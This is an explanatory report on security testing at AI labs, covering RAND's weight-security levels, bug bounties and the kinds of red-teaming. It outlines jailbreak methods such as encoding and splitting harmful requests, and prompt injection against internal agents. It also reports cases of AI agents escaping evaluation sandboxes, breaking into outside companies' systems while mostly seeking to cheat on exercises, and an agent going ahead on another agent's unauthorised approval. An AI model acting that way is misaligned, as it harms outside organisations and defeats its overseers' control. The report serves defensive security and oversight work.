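# Red-teaming and bug bounties at AI labs: when adversarial testing counts toward a security level

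## What is being protected, and what a security level is

Companies that build large AI models arrange for people to attack their systems. Some are contractors who try to break into the company's networks, and others are strangers who look for flaws on their own time and are paid if they find one. Several of these companies have also published policies that tie a model's capabilities to the security it must have, often defined by the kind of attacker the company should be able to stop. To judge whether a particular test supports such a commitment, an outsider first needs to know what the promised security level involves. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, defined five such levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and listed the measures that belong to each, including testing.

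### Model weights and why someone would steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model produces useful output, and they are stored in files that can run to terabytes for the largest models. Anyone who copies these files and knows the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, can run the model. RAND regards the architecture as much harder to keep secret than the weights, because many engineers have to know it and it might be possible to infer it from the weights.

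Stealing a trained model is attractive partly because the thief gets nearly all of the benefit for a small fraction of the cost. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting talent and infrastructure. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The other reason is misuse. A company that serves its model over the internet can use training, filters and monitoring to stop it from helping with harmful requests. These safeguards stop working once the weights are on somebody else's machine. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that a thief runs the model where the company cannot monitor it and can remove the trained-in refusals with some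 further training. The company also cannot recall the stolen copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a model among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second, citing reports about a Meta model and a Mistral model.

RAND's levels cover only the theft or copying of weights. They do not cover misuse of a model through its public interface or tampering with the model. They also do not apply to models whose developers publish the weights, because no one needs to steal those weights.

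Potential attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence services, and they include the company's own staff. Nevo illustrates the risk from staff with a chief executive who has 50 employees able to read the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. If the employees' loyalties are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. The assumption of independence is crude, and the 98 per cent is only an illustration (Nevo thinks it too generous), but the calculation explains why insiders are so prominent in RAND's middle level.

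### Attack vectors, attackers and levels

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Many are common in computer crime, such as exploiting outdated software, using stolen passwords, or finding a forgotten second copy of the weights on a badly protected server. Others, including bribery, extortion, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, have little to do with computers. RAND found a documented case of real use against some digital system for most of the vectors, and included a few based on expert opinion.

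The report then grades attackers from OC1 to OC5 by operational capacity, meaning what they can bring to a single operation. It defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the grade of attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

| Attacker grade | Rough upper limit of one operation | Matching security level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: the system can likely thwart amateur attempts. |
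| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000, own tools but no prior access | SL2: the system can likely thwart most professional attacks that are untargeted or of moderate effort. |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far less skill and money but real access | SL3: the system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. |
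| OC4, leading state-backed groups | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources | SL4: the system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. |
| OC5, top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | SL5: one could plausibly claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions. |

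The OC levels are not evenly spaced. From OC2 to OC3, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, the team grows from one person to ten, and insiders are included for the first time. An insider threat here is an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access, or someone who does so using their credentials. RAND puts insiders and criminal syndicates in one grade because robust defence against either costs about the same. The defences only partly overlap, so SL3 includes the measures needed against both. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

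Because the definitions use the words "likely" and "most", a successful theft would not by itself prove that a system had been below its security level. The definition of SL5 is the most hedged, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level.

Both scales are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, reprints them in full. It renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel set for know-how, so WSL3 and SL3 are the same level.

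### How the benchmark works

A definition like "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates" sets a goal but doesn't tell a security team how to reach it. For each level, RAND therefore describes a benchmark system, a list of concrete measures that it estimates to be the minimum for reaching the goal. For example, SL2 requires that weights stay on servers and never on laptops, and SL3 limits how many people may have the more flexible kinds of access to the weights.

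RAND assigned each measure to a level by asking experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector is for each grade of attacker. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three lower grades and higher for OC4 or OC5, so defences aimed at those eight are needed only from SL4 up. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation to account for needs that no single vector captures, such as backup defences when one fails.

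The evidence for the security levels is mostly expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including some from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies, and the scores roughly reflect the centre of their opinions. There may be no better source, since several of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Claims about SL2 are better supported than claims about SL4, because the experts agreed more about the lower levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed strongly about SL4 and SL5, with some thinking the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker and others thinking no system could ever seriously hinder OC5.

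Each level above SL1 includes the requirements of all the levels below it. The first item on the SL3 list, for example, is that the organisation has implemented everything in SL1 and SL2. The levels are cumulative because each of RAND's grades of attacker has all the capacities of the grades below it, so a state agency can also guess a weak password.

Strength against one attack vector does not make up for weakness against another, because many of the vectors are separate paths to the same files. A company that spends heavily on keeping intruders out of its network can still lose the weights to a bribed employee.

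### Four kinds of test at one imaginary lab

RAND names several kinds of security testing without defining them, so this report explains the terms using a hypothetical AI lab with three things to defend. The first is an API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to the model and get answers. The second is an office network, with the staff's laptops, email and code. The third is a weight store, a set of servers that hold the trained model and that only the API's machines and a few researchers can reach.

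A *penetration test* is an agreed attempt to break into a defined system in order to list its weaknesses. The lab hires a security firm, and they agree on the scope, meaning which systems the testers may attack and which methods they may use. Suppose they agree on three weeks of testing against the API and the office network. The testers report that one server lacks its latest updates and that a former contractor's account still works. The lab fixes both problems, but it has learned nothing about the security of the weight store, which was out of scope.

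In a *red-team exercise*, a team imitates a particular adversary pursuing a particular goal, such as a criminal group that wants a copy of the weights. The team chooses its own route. If it gets in through a researcher's laptop and reaches the weight store before anyone notices, the lab learns that this path exists and that its monitoring missed an intruder on it. The lab does not get a full list of its weaknesses, because the team ignores any flaw that does not help it reach its goal.

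A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a published scope. For example, a lab might publish a web page that lists the rules and payment amounts, and that covers the API but not the office network or the systems that store the model weights. Anyone may take part, and the lab does not choose who looks for flaws or how hard they try.

A *vulnerability disclosure programme* is a channel and a set of rules for reporting flaws, without a promise of payment. Someone who finds an exposed file server at the lab, for example, can look up where to report it and what will happen next. A lab can run such a programme alongside a bounty and give it a wider scope than the bounty.

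People do not always distinguish between these terms. Even RAND groups penetration tests and red-team exercises under one heading, and it uses "vulnerability-discovery programs" for what is presumably much the same thing as what most of the industry calls vulnerability disclosure. A lab's announcement that it has been "red-teamed" may therefore describe either of the first two activities, and readers need the details to tell which.

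### What "counting toward" a level can mean

In RAND's lists, testing becomes more demanding from one level to the next:

- At SL1 the organisation's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year.
- At SL2 an accredited outside organisation must review and penetration-test the system before anyone considers it secure, and the organisation runs bug-bounty and vulnerability-discovery programmes.
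- At SL3 penetration testing becomes continuous and extends to the buildings. RAND adds what it calls advanced red-teaming, with six conditions on the team, its funding, its access and its targets.
- At SL4 the outside red team needs a track record against capable foreign intelligence services, and a team starts from inside the protected servers and tries to get information out.
- At SL5 the organisation also hunts for crucial flaws that nobody has yet reported, such as zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

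Outside testing accounts for only two of the roughly forty measures that the SL2 benchmark adds to those of SL1, so no test, however good, is enough to reach a level. Suppose the imaginary lab hires an excellent red team, meets all six of RAND's conditions, and the team fails to get the weights. If researchers still keep copies of the weights on their laptops, the lab misses a requirement of SL2 and therefore doesn't meet the SL3 benchmark either. It would also fall short of SL3 if it had no programme against insider threats, or if its security team had only five people, because SL3 calls for at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger.

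No one awards security levels. RAND states that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls the benchmarks preliminary and says they "roughly achieve" each level. In a separate study of high-risk sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identified four foundations of compliance regimes: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and means of enforcement. The 2024 benchmarks offer something like a draft of the security requirements, but they provide no inspector and no penalty for a lab that falls short.

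A test counts toward a level when it fits the description of a testing measure that RAND lists there, or achieves the same thing in another way. RAND allows for the second case. It intends the benchmarks to distinguish organisations that *consistently* fall short of what experts expect from those that reach similar goals in a slightly different way, so one departure from the list is weak evidence of failure. Whoever claims that a different test is equivalent must then explain why. If the imaginary lab replaced its bug bounty with a permanent team of hired outside researchers, it might well have done as much for its security as SL2 calls for, but an outsider could judge that only if the lab said who the researchers were and what they were allowed to attack.

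A test can also bear on a level indirectly, as evidence about the other measures. If a lab believes it has put access control and monitoring in place, but a red team gets in through a researcher's laptop, at least one of those measures does not work as intended. By carrying out the testing measure, the lab has learned that it is further from the level than it thought.

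## Testing the model and testing the company's systems

AI labs use "red-teaming" for several activities that share little beyond an imagined adversary. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the American practice to Cold War simulations that RAND ran for the US government, with a red team playing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams against classified computer systems. By the same account, few people in AI without a military or security background knew about red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The term is now common in the field and often refers to exercises in which people prompt a model to bring out incorrect or harmful behaviour. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red-teaming now concentrates on the model and neglects the systems around it, and that most AI experts fail to consider threats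 from insiders.

A red team could attack the imaginary lab from the previous section in three places. It could send prompts through the API to try to make the model help with something the lab forbids. It could try to get from the office network to the weight store and copy the files. Or it could put an AI agent (a model that runs code and uses tools over many steps) into a sealed test environment and see whether the agent gets out. The lab could announce any of these as red-teaming, but each supports a different claim.

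### Two standards in one policy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the clearest division between protecting a model from misuse and protecting its weights from theft. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives each AI Safety Level (ASL) a deployment standard for the first and a security standard for the second. The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. ASL-3 has no fixed relation to RAND's SL3, because Anthropic drew up its own list of attackers and names the RAND report only as one of several sources of guidance to follow "where appropriate".

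Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints both standards, each with its own red-teaming requirement. For the deployment standard, red-teaming must show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with the other tools they have. Anthropic doesn't set a number of hours, level of access or pass mark, reasoning that the right threshold depends on how well it can monitor use and fix weaknesses.

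To meet the security standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Testing should be periodic, independent and broad in scope, and done by expert red-teamers who are well known in the industry and have been recognized in competitive challenges.

A model can need one standard without the other. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons requires both. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic requires only the security standard and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Even a flawless jailbreak test of this second model would not help meet the security requirement.

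Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so the wording above comes from the earlier version. The division survives, at least in Anthropic's reporting. One of the company's risk reports still refers to models under ASL-3 protections and covers real-time filters and weight security under separate headings.

| Activity | Target | What counts as a break | Who does it | Requirement it can help to satisfy |
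| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard testing | The model's refusals, and the filters and monitoring around it | Forbidden answers that are detailed and reliable enough to use | Lab staff, bounty hunters, invited experts, government institutes | The red-teaming criterion of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard |
| Infrastructure testing | The devices, networks, suppliers, buildings and people between an outsider and the weights | A copy of the weights, or a position from which to take one | Security firms, the lab's own security team, bounty hunters | The audit criterion of the ASL-3 Security Standard, and RAND's testing measures |
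| Containment testing | The boundary around an agent in training or under evaluation | The agent reaches a network or machine outside the boundary | The lab's security and research staff, sometimes with AI models as attackers | The lab's own rules for research systems, and in part RAND's SL4 exercise that starts inside the protected servers |

Labs also use "red-teaming" to mean having experts probe what a model can do. For example, some outside partners told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. This work helps labs decide which protections a model needs, but it does not test those protections.

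### Attacking the safeguards

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a range of forbidden requests. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects that someone without expertise who wanted to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that works once would be of little use to them. Its main defence is Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful content.

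Anthropic tested a prototype in public from 3 to 10 February 2025 with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms. Participants used a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers and had to pass eight levels, each with a question that the system was supposed to block. A grader compared their answers with a checklist of details and told them how they had done. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and $55,000 paid to four teams that passed every level. One team used a single universal jailbreak throughout, another used a technique that HackerOne calls borderline universal, and the other two combined several separate jailbreaks.

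However, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives 339 as the number of people who got past the classifiers on the first question. If that is correct, an unknown number of others tried and failed at that question, and four in 339 overstates how often people succeeded.

Anthropic estimates that each successful red-teamer needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after seven answers had passed, the last question took at least three more hours. The jailbroken answers also tended to contain less information than those of a model without safeguards. On the sixth question, for example, the passing answers scored 6.0 on the checklist, compared with 9.6 for the unguarded model. Anthropic describes this gap as consistent, although the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on the second question, 4.8 against 4.4. It also acknowledges that participants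 moved on as soon as an answer passed, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

One team therefore did within a week what the classifiers were meant to prevent, using perhaps a little more than a working week of skilled effort. A real attacker can take longer than a week, but might lack help that the participants had. On the sixth question, the participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, while a would-be weapons maker without expertise has nobody to tell him that an answer is wrong.

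Anthropic had earlier invited 405 red-teamers to attack another version of the system, and none found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours. The outcomes may differ because of the classifiers or because of who took part.

The challenge also did not test the product that Anthropic later sold. The production classifiers were smaller, Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests, and at first they covered only biological weapons, whereas the challenge was about chemical ones. To address this, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from an earlier bounty against the release candidate, which blocked 98.3 per cent of them, compared with 93.1 per cent for the system used in the 3,000 hours of testing. This is reassuring about old attacks, but a replay cannot adapt to the new defence as a person would. The figure of 50 hours applies only to one prototype in February 2025,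 not to any model released since.

Anthropic's case for meeting the deployment standard allows for occasional universal jailbreaks and relies heavily on fixing them quickly. In one experiment, the company trained its filter on machine-made variations of attacks from the first half of a set of about 16,000 prompts, and the success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the new filter took under an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. Anthropic expects that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

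Government testers worked under quite different conditions from the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that assess AI systems. They had versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. Anthropic also gave them prototypes before release, documents on the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores for each attempt.

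With this access the institutes found several universal jailbreaks. Some disguised harmful requests by encoding them or splitting them into innocent-looking pieces. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective one. Anthropic could patch some of the weaknesses directly, but in one case it concluded that a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguards, which suggests the testers had found a flaw in the design.

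The account comes from the company under test and gives no figures for hours or attempts, so the institutes' testing cannot be compared with the 50 hours of the public challenge. Anthropic's statement that the institutes "materially improved the security of our systems" can also mislead, because every specific weakness it lists was in the safeguards and nothing in the account concerns the protection of weights.

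### What a jailbreak result implies about theft

Infrastructure testers start from a different map. For ASL-3, Anthropic considered six routes to the weights:

- compromised employee devices
- attacks through suppliers of software or cloud services
- physical break-ins and coercion of staff
- attacks on servers and interfaces that face the internet
- the misuse of limited access to gain more
- the removal of the data itself

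Hardly any of this involves asking the model a question.

Jailbreaking a model does not expose its weights, even if it defeats every safeguard. A jailbreaker only exchanges text with the model, which uses its weights to produce answers but has no way to read them out. Conversely, suppose the imaginary lab's safeguards hold through ten thousand hours of red-teaming, but a researcher keeps a copy of the weights on a laptop. Anyone who steals the laptop can run the model without the safeguards.

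If someone steals a model's weights, every jailbreak result becomes irrelevant for the stolen copy, but a jailbreak does not expose the weights to theft. Anthropic's safeguards report covers seven ways in which someone might get sustained help from Claude with a weapon, two of which involve stealing the weights. Anthropic judges both unlikely, mainly because of the controls under its security standard, and the challenge and the 50 hours play no part in that judgment. In the deployment standard, Anthropic also notes that the red-teaming criterion may be impossible to meet for a model whose weights are public.

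A lab can also tolerate more failures in a model's safeguards than in the security of its weights. It can put a better filter in service within days of discovering a jailbreak, but it cannot recall a stolen file. A break on one day in ten would be respectable for safeguards but disastrous for the weight store.

A jailbreak result is perhaps very weak evidence about protection against theft, since a company that pays for careful testing of its filters may be careful elsewhere too. But this is a guess about the organisation's character, and safeguards and infrastructure require different skills and may well be handled by different teams.

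Outsiders are likely to confuse the two kinds of testing because labs publish much more about one than the other. Anthropic has released participant numbers, hours and scores for tests of its safeguards. For its infrastructure, it names kinds of controls and mentions that red-team exercises and penetration tests take place, but it has not published comparable results. It has a decent reason to withhold them, since a list of the ways testers reached the weights would help thieves. A published red-teaming result with many numbers is therefore probably about safeguards.

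### Keeping an agent inside its test environment

To find out how dangerous a model could be, labs have agents attempt hacking exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside. The sandbox has to contain the agents without the safeguards that would be on for paying customers.

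Containment failed in July 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents under evaluation used previously unknown flaws to escape through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They reached the internet and found login credentials that other people had left exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July, without human direction, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on their exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the evaluation, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. A containment test that gives agents only solvable tasks would therefore miss the conditions under which these agents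 broke out.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it should not have had. OpenAI adds in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation. The company repaired the package service in early July and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

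Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the main source on the warnings missed in May and June.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had reached the internet during evaluations on three occasions and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI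 models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes the incidents to a configuration error that left the models with open internet access, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. To cover both kinds of failure, a containment test must check that the boundary exists and then whether a capable agent can break it.

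These incidents are the best evidence that containment is a separate target for testing. Nobody jailbroke a public product, and OpenAI's summary reports no theft of weights, so good results on the other two targets would not have ruled the incidents out. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during the same evaluation. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Testing ChatGPT as customers use it would therefore have greatly understated the same model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the sandbox. The harm to Hugging Face also falls outside RAND's levels.

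The targets can still overlap. On 19 July agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and such a breach threatens the security of the model weights if the cluster can reach them. OpenAI has since tightened access to weights, put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk model code, and begun developing a way for its own models to attack these boundaries continuously. It also estimates that its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well it would detect the next one.

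### Attacks that cross from one target to another

A customer of the imaginary lab could write a prompt that makes the model run a program that takes over one of the API's machines. Someone hunting for jailbreaks might well discover this attack, because it begins with a prompt. But the API's machines can reach the weight store, so the attacker would then be about as close to the weights as an intruder with a stolen password. The discovery therefore belongs with the infrastructure results, and a penetration test would miss it if the scope left out the programs that the model can run. This route is hard to dismiss as theoretical after OpenAI's experience, since the agents there also began with only the ability to run code in a sandbox.

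A fault in the company's systems can also have the same effect as a jailbreak, without anyone devising one. For example, a server fault might take the filters offline and let harmful answers through. Anthropic treats jailbreaks that result from infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities, and lists stronger infrastructure as a possible remedy.

Extraction through the API is harder to classify. The weights produce every answer, so in principle a large collection of answers carries some information about them. An attacker could try to exploit this with harmless questions and without breaking into any server, so neither a jailbreak hunt nor an ordinary penetration test would be likely to catch him. Anthropic limits the flow of data out of the machines that hold the weights. Such limits work because the files are so large, but a slow leak through normal answers might never trigger them.

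How to classify such an attack depends on what the attacker obtains. If he recovers actual weights, even for a small part of the model, the attack is theft and belongs under weight security. If he trains another model to imitate the answers, he has copied some of the model's behaviour but none of its weights. A useful test would give someone an ordinary customer account and a large query budget, and measure how much of the weights, if any, they can reconstruct.

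The most awkward case is an agent that works inside the lab with an employee's permissions, because a weakness in the model can then create an insider threat. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to help review routine changes to its code. An outsider could hide instructions in material that such an agent reads. If the agent follows them, the outsider gains an employee's access without stealing a password. OpenAI's agents were not reliably suspicious of this kind of influence. One stopped because an action seemed unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted an approval that it had no authority to give.

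Safeguard testers can measure how often an outsider manages to hijack the agent. Determined testers have regularly found universal jailbreaks, so a lab would be unwise to assume that hijacking never succeeds. The lab learns more about the security of its weights from an exercise that assumes the agent has already been hijacked, where the red team starts with the agent's permissions and tries to reach the weight store. Because RAND's SL3 covers insiders, the result would be direct evidence about that level, regardless of how often jailbreaks succeeded.

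## What makes a red team advanced

A red team that starts with a hijacked agent's permissions has a large head start. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, advanced red-teaming includes several such advantages, with the lab giving its testers the system's design and code, employee credentials and nearly any other access they request. The lab also has to find very good testers and fund them well. An ordinary commissioned security test usually involves much less access, skill and funding.

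In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo explained that nobody has a good way to establish from first principles that a system is secure. No fixed list of checks can establish this either, because one badly written line of code can undermine everything else. But a lab can let very capable people try to steal the weights and see if they succeed. For the result to mean much, the team has to be a reasonable substitute for the attacker the lab is worried about. Otherwise, Nevo warns, the exercise produces a false sense of security.

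### How testing grows from SL1 to SL5

| Level | Testing that the level adds | Who does it | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | A search for flaws in the system | The lab's own security team, which may be one person | At least once a year |
| SL2 | An external review and penetration test, plus a bug bounty and a vulnerability disclosure programme | An accredited outside organisation for the review, and outsiders in general for the two programmes | Before anyone considers the system secure, with no interval for repeats |
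| SL3 | Penetration testing that concentrates on the interface to the weights, penetration testing of the buildings, and advanced red-teaming | The lab's security team for the first, an outside team for the red-teaming, and nobody in particular for the buildings | Continuously for the first, with no figure for the other two |
| SL4 | Research into new attacks on the interface to the weights, red-teaming of the physical protection around them, and attempts by software and by people to get information out of the protected servers | An outside red team with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, though the exfiltration attempts can fall to any team | Continuously for the research and the software, with no figure for the rest |
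| SL5 | A search for zero-days and other crucial flaws | A dedicated team of top specialists | No figure |

A lab at SL3 still runs the annual reviews, the accredited test and the bounty. RAND describes the SL2 practices as "relatively basic".

Testers also start with more access at higher security levels. At SL3 they can start as an employee, and at SL4 some start on the server that holds the weights and look for a way to get information out. The automated version of this SL4 test is a program, placed among the protected servers, that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the servers aren't fully isolated. The program can only try routes that someone thought to give it, which is presumably why RAND also wants people to look for creative ones.

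Few private testers are likely to have a record against foreign intelligence services, and many of those who do probably gained it in government. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists giving AI developers wider access to government penetration testing as one way for industry and government to cooperate voluntarily. In the strictest regime the paper sketches, where security standards are enforced by law, independent government penetration tests are one way to check compliance.

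The table also shows that RAND specifies few numbers, and none for the budget, duration or frequency of advanced red-teaming. A lab that hired one excellent team three years ago could claim to have met the requirement without contradicting its wording. The six conditions give more detail about what such a test should contain.

### An elite external team

RAND asks for a third-party team that is "extremely capable" and can effectively simulate an attacker of the relevant grade. Such teams will commonly include people who have worked at organisations like Google's Project Zero, a group that searches for zero-days, though RAND doesn't require this. It also mentions a proven record of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and knowledge of operating-system internals and of the techniques of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that stay inside a victim's network for a long time.

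This condition represents the attackers' skill. An external OC3 operation can involve ten experienced professionals, so testers who are clearly less skilled will miss things that a criminal syndicate would find. Routine tests often rely heavily on standard toolkits that look for known flaws. RAND points out that these toolkits let even people with extremely limited expertise probe a system systematically. A test that used little else would therefore simulate an amateur attacker.

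An advanced red team also needs skills that brilliant programmers may lack. Nevo said in the same interview that the team needs a diverse set of skills because the ways to reach the weights include physical break-ins and manipulating people.

The team has to be external partly so that people outside the lab can trust the result. Nevo argues that a company's employees can't be the only people vouching for its security when the public or a government relies on the assessment. An outside team also doesn't share the assumptions of the people who built the system, although hoping to be hired again can bias it in other ways.

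Good evidence for this condition would be about the people who did the work, because a large firm can have world-class researchers and still send two recent graduates. The lab could describe the testers' experience and the kinds of flaws they had found before, without naming anyone. Accreditation, which RAND requires of the SL2 testers, is useful evidence that a firm has met a minimum standard, but that standard is well below "extremely capable".

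### Substantial funding

RAND says the outside team should receive enough money "to pull off complicated attacks". The closest thing to a benchmark is the OC3 limit of ten people, several months and $1 million. If "several months" means four, that is 40 person-months of work, compared with about one for two testers who spend two weeks on a system.

Matching the attackers' budget may still not be enough. Under the OC3 definition, the attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, and the $1 million covers only the operation. RAND also notes that state-backed groups reuse their tools, so one more attack costs them much less than developing the capability did. A red team with the same budget but no such stock of tools would get less for its money. The lab can make up the difference with more money or better access, since a team that has the design documents doesn't have to spend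 months working out how the system fits together.

In a routine test, the lab and the firm usually agree on a price and an end date in advance. If the testers find something promising on the second-last day, they write it up as a possible concern and stop, whereas a criminal group would keep going. Substantial funding should therefore include a way to extend the work when there is a good lead.

How the lab pays its red team also matters, although none of the six conditions mentions it. Nevo suggested in the interview that a red team's compensation should depend partly on whether it succeeds. He has heard organisations say that their red teams always get in but that the defenders always detect them. This is not very reassuring if the testers were paid only for getting in, because they had no reason to spend time hiding. The security team also shouldn't receive reports on what the testers are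 doing, because that would make detection less meaningful.

A lab could show that it met the funding condition by publishing the number of person-days, the length of the engagement and whether the testers could extend it. A total price would help less, because it doesn't show how many people did the work.

### Access to design and code

A tester in a *black-box* test knows only what an outsider could find out. In *white-box* testing, which RAND requires at SL3, the lab gives the tester the system's design and code. *Grey-box* testing covers the arrangements in between.

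Suppose the imaginary lab's weight store checks every request against a list of permitted users, but an old maintenance function skips the check. A black-box tester sends a request, gets a refusal and has no reason to suspect that the function exists. A tester who can read the code can find it. A black-box tester might find it too, but that would depend on luck and time.

An attacker can make up for missing documents with time. RAND says that a defender at SL3 must assume attackers have unexpected knowledge or capabilities, partly because they may have "spent more time researching the system than its developers". The code can also leak, or a former engineer can remember how it works. Giving testers the code saves months of research that the lab would otherwise have to pay for.

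Black-box testing is still good at showing what a stranger can see from the internet and whether the defenders notice someone looking around. A lab that ran only white-box tests could miss a forgotten server that isn't in any of its design documents. Since the SL3 benchmark includes the SL2 measures, an SL3 lab should have some black-box testing anyway.

"White-box" means something different when people test models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use "white-box access" to mean full access to a model's weights, architecture and training data. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, was published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. RAND's condition concerns the design and code of the system that protects the weights, so an infrastructure team can do white-box testing without seeing the weights.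 A lab that reports "white-box testing by external experts" should say which kind it means.

Evidence for this condition would include a list of the parts of the system whose code the testers had and the date they got it, because code that arrives in the last week of a three-month engagement is of little use. The lab should also confirm that the code matched what was running.

### Employee credentials

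RAND wants the outside team to have employee credentials so that it can test defenses against insider threats. With those credentials, the team can act as a disgruntled employee, an employee who has been bribed or threatened, or a hacker who has stolen an employee's login.

A red team can properly test some attacks, such as bribery and extortion, only by assuming that they have succeeded. The experts RAND consulted scored both at 4 out of 5 for OC3 attackers, which means a 60 to 80 per cent chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company. Both score 1 for the two lower grades of attacker. Testers can't ethically threaten an engineer's family, so a lab can instead assume that somebody has given in and find out what the attacker could do next.

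Routine tests often include fake emails that try to get employees to reveal their passwords. If nobody falls for them, the testers learn something about staff training but not what an attacker could reach with a stolen password. If somebody does, the password may belong to a recruiter with no access to anything important.

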